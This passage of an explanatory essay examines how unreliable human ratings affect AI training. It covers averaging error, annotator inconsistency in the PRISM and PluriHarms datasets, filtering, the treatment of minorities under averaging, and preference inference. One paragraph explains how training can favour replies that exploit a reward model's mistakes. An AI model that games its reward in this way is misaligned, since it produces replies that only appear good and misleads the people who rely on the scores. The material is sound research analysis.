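If the chatbots steered people, the first two groups would give different answers. Random assignment gives the groups roughly the same mix of values, so if 60% of one group and 40% of the other favour the young, the choice of chatbot produced the difference. If a chatbot helped people work out their views, their first answers would match their later judgements more closely, for example 80% after the neutral chatbot against 70% after the fixed list. A chatbot could do both, by making some people's views clearer and pushing others towards a particular view.

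A better match would be convincing only if the groups also agreed with one another at the later session. If they still differed after everyone had seen the same facts and arguments, the steering had lasted, and people's later judgements would be a biased standard. The group with the fixed list helps detect any steering that the chatbots share. Rahman's three chatbots came from different companies but all shifted people the same way, so comparing them only with one another would have hidden the shift.

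## What happens when unreliable answers are averaged or used to train AI

Researchers and AI developers rarely act on one person's answer. They average many answers, count votes or train a model on them, and often expect the errors to cancel out. If the answers are independent and come from the same population, the expected squared error of their average is:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / number of answers

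The bias is the difference between the average of unlimited answers and what the researchers want to know, such as the average rating people would give after careful thought. The variance measures how widely single answers scatter, and its square root is the standard deviation. Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request to an AI system is, with a bias of 5 points and a standard deviation of 25. With five raters, the expected squared error of the average is 5² + 25²/5 = 150, so the typical error is about 12 points (√150). With 1,000 raters it is about 5 points, and adding more raters cannot bring it below the 5-point bias.

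Averaging removes random errors, such as misclicks and the effects of whatever happened to come to mind. It doesn't remove errors that push everyone the same way, such as those caused by slanted wording or a missing option. Errors that raters partly share are nearly as hard to average out. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of just 0.1, the average of 1,000 raters is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones.

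Scatter in people's ratings can come from disagreement between people or from inconsistency within each person. If people's settled views have a standard deviation of 20 points and each person's ratings vary around their own view by 15, single ratings will have a standard deviation of 25, because 20² + 15² = 25². A second group, whose views differ by only 7 points but whose ratings vary by 24, would show the same total even though its members mostly agree and answer erratically. Researchers can't tell the two groups apart from one rating per person, but they can if some people rate the same thing twice.

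### Repeated ratings in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out what kind of answers they have before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds:

| Kind of answer | Where it comes from | Typical sign | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference | Large swings on content that gives no reason for a preference | Leave it out or give it less weight |
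| Constructed preference | The annotator builds a preference from whatever stands out | Changes with wording or context | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | The annotator misunderstands the task or isn't paying attention | Ratings that make no sense, such as praise for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Mostly stable over time and across wordings | Train on it, and keep track of disagreement |

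To tell these apart, developers can repeat an item later, reword it, or swap the order of two replies. They can also check whether an annotator's ratings are consistent across different items that involve the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues tried some of these tests on two existing datasets. One, PRISM, contains people's ratings of language models' replies. The other, from *PluriHarms* (2026), contains 100 annotators' harm ratings of requests chosen to range from harmless to clearly harmful. *PluriHarms* found systematic disagreement about these requests.

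Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical content twice. They found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores were at least 15 points apart. But in 70 of the 136, the person had rated different replies to the same prompt, and a good reply and a bad one should get different scores. They also report that the median annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, a figure that appears to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs. In that pool, about 55% of all pairs conflicted, and this share hardly changed when the prompts had to be more alike or even identical. Differences between the replies may explain these conflicts too.

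The strictest test left 44 cases in which an annotator gave clearly different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The researchers classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another was shown a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could be considered either balanced or evasive, and scored it at 87 and then 54. In one of the measurement artefacts, the model only repeated the user's prompt, and the annotator scored this at 47 once and at 1 another time.

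The 57% applies only to the 44 cases already found to be inconsistent, not to ratings in general. If the dataset contained 400 exact repeats, for example, 25 non-attitudes would be about 6% of them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate the overall rate. The cases also provide little evidence about moral questions, since only four involved contested values and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. Most of the non-attitudes were about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, partly because the researchers identified non-attitudes by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the matter.

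### Ratings of equivalent requests

For the harm ratings, the researchers compared scores that the same annotators had given to similar requests. They judged three pairs of requests to be equally harmful:

| Subject of the pair | Average rating of the first request | Average rating of the second | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
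| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override "boron control systems" while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate "boron levels" while suppressing automatic shutdown.

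The averages show which of these differences matter for a large dataset. Many people rated the two requests about the app very differently, but some rated one higher and some the other, so the averages are almost the same. Adding more annotators would not remove the 15-point gap between the reactor requests. If the two reactor requests are equally harmful, at least one of their averages must be wrong by 7 points or more.

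Similar requests are not always equivalent. One request about the app includes the words "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps. When the researchers compared two requests about self-injury, they treated a stated wish to avoid harm as a reason for a lower rating, so by their own standard the two app requests may differ too. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. Some annotators would also have rated an identical request differently the second time, so the 16.7% includes ordinary variation as well as any effect of wording.

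In four other pairs, the researchers expected the more severe request to get a higher rating, but in 7.9% of cases annotators rated the milder one more than 15 points higher. One annotator gave 100 to a request to describe children tormenting a stray cat, and 6 to a request for a story about days of abuse with details of the injuries. These reversals are better evidence of careless or improvised answers, because it is hard to think of a value that would justify them.

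The paper's broader figure for this dataset, that 36% of ratings of similar pairs were inconsistent, is too high to take at face value. It counts all 240 gaps of at least 15 points as inconsistent, but in about 106 of them the annotator gave a clearly higher rating to the request that the researchers considered more harmful.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked what would happen if developers left out the less consistent annotators. They sorted the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator:

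inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of her ratings

A ratio well below 1 means an annotator rated requests on the same theme more alike than requests picked at random. Most annotators averaged less than 1, so their ratings were not just random. But careful judgment can also raise the ratio. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild privacy violations from severe ones will have a higher ratio than someone who rates them all 70.

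The more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The paper describes this gap as the shift that filtering would produce, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, because that average lies midway between the two equal halves. The limits of the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. When every request in a theme is appalling, ratings cluster near 100, which makes them look both severe and consistent.

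To see whether filtering changes decisions, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators at random and called a request harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing inconsistent annotators flipped this majority label for 18.6% of requests. The paper's appendix lists 17 requests whose label flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the label for only about 11% of requests.

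Labels based on five people are fragile. If 55% of all annotators consider a request harmful, most of a random group of five will judge it not harmful 41% of the time. If removing less consistent annotators changes a label, the new label isn't necessarily more accurate. Those annotators were also more permissive, so leaving them out could remove a point of view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

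### Whether training overcomes the errors

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that existing methods already work well because inconsistencies average out over large datasets. They reply that some inconsistencies are systematic, and mathematically, averaging does not remove systematic errors. A second objection is that statisticians can add terms to the model for careless annotators or unusual items. The researchers accept this but say that non-attitudes and constructed preferences need different treatment, because constructed preferences contain some information about values and non-attitudes contain none. A model also can't correct for the effect of a phrase unless the dataset contains ratings collected with and without it.

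Inattention probably explains some of the annotators' inconsistencies, such as the score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who had passed attention checks, and that they varied with wording and content. The researchers also found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted who was inconsistent only weakly, if at all, so developers can't avoid the problem by recruiting a different kind of person.

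The low cost of repeating items is a fairly convincing answer to the objection about expense. In the paper's example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents a rating, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a bill of $5,000. Rewording items is harder because someone has to write equivalent versions.

Another objection is that AI developers may come to rely less on human ratings. The researchers reply that human judgement still determines what counts as safe or acceptable, even if developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. The last objection is that the problem may be too rare to affect finished models. The researchers agree that the evidence on this is incomplete, because their results come from two datasets and they did not compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered ratings.

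Leftover errors probably matter more in training than in a survey, because training steers the language model towards high-scoring replies, and a reply can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose that the quality of replies and the reward model's errors both follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points. The best-scoring of 100 replies will be about 28 points above average according to the reward model, but its true quality will be only about 22 points above average. If the reward model has learned to associate some phrase with harmless requests, even when the request is harmful, training will favour replies that take advantage of the mistake.

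### When people disagree

Even if better questions eliminated all mistakes in their answers, people may still disagree about which patient should get a kidney. Collecting more answers would then only measure the disagreement more precisely. Somebody would still have to decide how to combine the views, and several common methods give minorities less than proportional influence.

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed a method for combining Moral Machine visitors' decisions about self-driving cars. The researchers estimated how much weight each visitor gave to features such as age, then averaged the weights over all visitors. A car would use the average weights to score its options and choose the better one. The 1.3 million visitors made 18.3 million comparisons, or about 14 each. That is too few to measure one person's weights well, but averaging over so many people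 removes most of the random error.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, asked how this averaging affects a minority. They assumed a population of two groups, in which everyone in a group has the same weights and reports them honestly. In kidney allocation, for example, 70% of people might care only about years of life gained and 30% only about time on the waiting list. The averaged weights are then 0.7 for years and 0.3 for waiting. When the groups favour different patients, the minority's patient wins only if their lead in waiting time is more than 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) the other patient's lead in years of life gained. If differences in the two features are equally common and measured on comparable scales, the minority's patient wins about 26% of these disputes, although the minority is 30% of the population.

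The general formula treats each set of weights as an arrow:

minority's share of disputes = angle between the average and the majority / angle between the minority and the majority

In the example, the groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart and the average arrow is 23 degrees from the majority's, so the minority wins 26% of disputes. The minority wins a smaller share as the groups move further apart. At 150 degrees, the groups agree on only one case in six, and the same 30% minority wins about one dispute in eight.

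Taking a majority vote on every case would be even harsher, because the 30% would lose every dispute. AI developers often do this when they train reward models on the majority label alone. If seven in ten annotators consistently prefer one kind of reply, their preference will look unanimous in the training data. Repeating the questions would not reveal the problem, because each annotator may answer the same way every time.

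People can also misreport their preferences to gain influence. In the kidney example, the majority could claim to favour patients who have waited less, with a weight of about −0.43 on waiting time. This would cancel the minority's weight of 1, since 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1 is about zero. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, no such point exists. This kind of misreporting is probably a smaller concern for ordinary surveys, because participants seldom know how others will answer or how researchers will use the results. Unlike the loss of influence under averaging, it requires dishonesty.

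Feffer and colleagues discuss two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to exaggerate in their setting, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The other method picks one person at random and follows her preferences. A 30% minority has a 30% chance of deciding, and nobody gains by lying. However, many people would object to deciding matters of life and death by lottery. The method also gives up the main benefit of averaging, because the result contains the slips and passing moods of whoever is picked. Researchers could reduce this problem by questioning each person several times before the draw.

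### Separating values from errors

Developers could filter and combine answers more easily if they knew which ones expressed values and which were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that nobody can work this out from behaviour alone, however much of it they observe. Observers see only a person's choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann explain using two parts. The reward function specifies how much she values each outcome, and the planner, which includes all her biases, turns those values into choices.

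Suppose a participant can give a kidney to patient A, who would gain 25 years of life, or patient B, who would gain 10. She chooses A, and in every other pair she also chooses whoever would gain more. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Value of choosing A | Value of choosing B | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and values years of life | 25 | 10 | Takes the option she values most |
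| Anti-rational, and values the opposite | −25 | −10 | Takes the option she values least |
| Values nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit of picking whoever gains more years |

All three accounts predict the same choice for every possible pair, so asking more questions of this kind can't show which is correct. But an AI system that acted on the second account would try to give kidneys to the patients who would benefit least.

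Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether the second account is much more complicated than the first. They measured an account's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the first account into the second takes little more than two minus signs, one for the values and one for the planner, so the programs are almost equally long in any reasonable programming language. Simplicity therefore doesn't favour the rational account over its opposite.

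Preferring simpler accounts may even lead developers to the wrong one. A realistic account of a person has to specify her biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. An account that assumes she wants whatever she chooses can leave these details out. If developers always preferred the shortest account, they would treat every slip in the kidney survey as a value. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such crude accounts are among the simplest. They conjecture that the realistic account is more complex, and support this with evidence of how varied and detailed human irrationality is.

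The difficulty also arises when people act in line with their values. In another example, Alice holds a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She stays in. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These aims are opposite, and both are ordinary.

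In practice, people would watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would help, but only because people already make assumptions about how others think. They call these normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share many of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. Several could rule out the anti-rational account:

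- People are more likely to choose an option the more they value it. This removes the anti-rational account at once, but if a person makes the same mistake repeatedly, it will look like a value.
- People have certain known biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Researchers can then estimate the bias and the values together, provided they have described the bias correctly.
- The process inside a person's head shows what she is aiming at. If Alice calculates her odds from the cards, she is probably playing for money. Somebody still has to establish what each part of the process represents.
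- People are usually sincere when they say what they value or admit to a mistake.

If researchers assume that people write sincerely, they can use written answers to help identify mistaken choices, which they can't do from the choices alone. If a participant writes that she wants to save as many years of life as possible, and later says that she marked patient B by accident, researchers have a reason to treat the mark as an error. Without the assumption, her words don't prove anything, because an anti-rational person might write the opposite of what she thinks. Researchers also can't simply accept a person's account of her own mistakes. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, people's views about their own rationality vary with culture and even with the order of questions.

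Ghafouri and colleagues make similar assumptions in their tests. They treat a greeting as something nobody could have a strong preference about, and they expect equally dangerous requests to get equal ratings. Most people would probably accept both assumptions, but neither follows from the ratings.

Developers can at least test how much their conclusions depend on such assumptions. In the kidney survey, they could make two estimates of how much weight the participant gives to age, one treating each changed answer as a slip and the other treating it as a change of mind. If both estimates rank the patients in the same order, the choice of assumption doesn't affect the ranking. If not, they need to ask the participant which answers she stands by.
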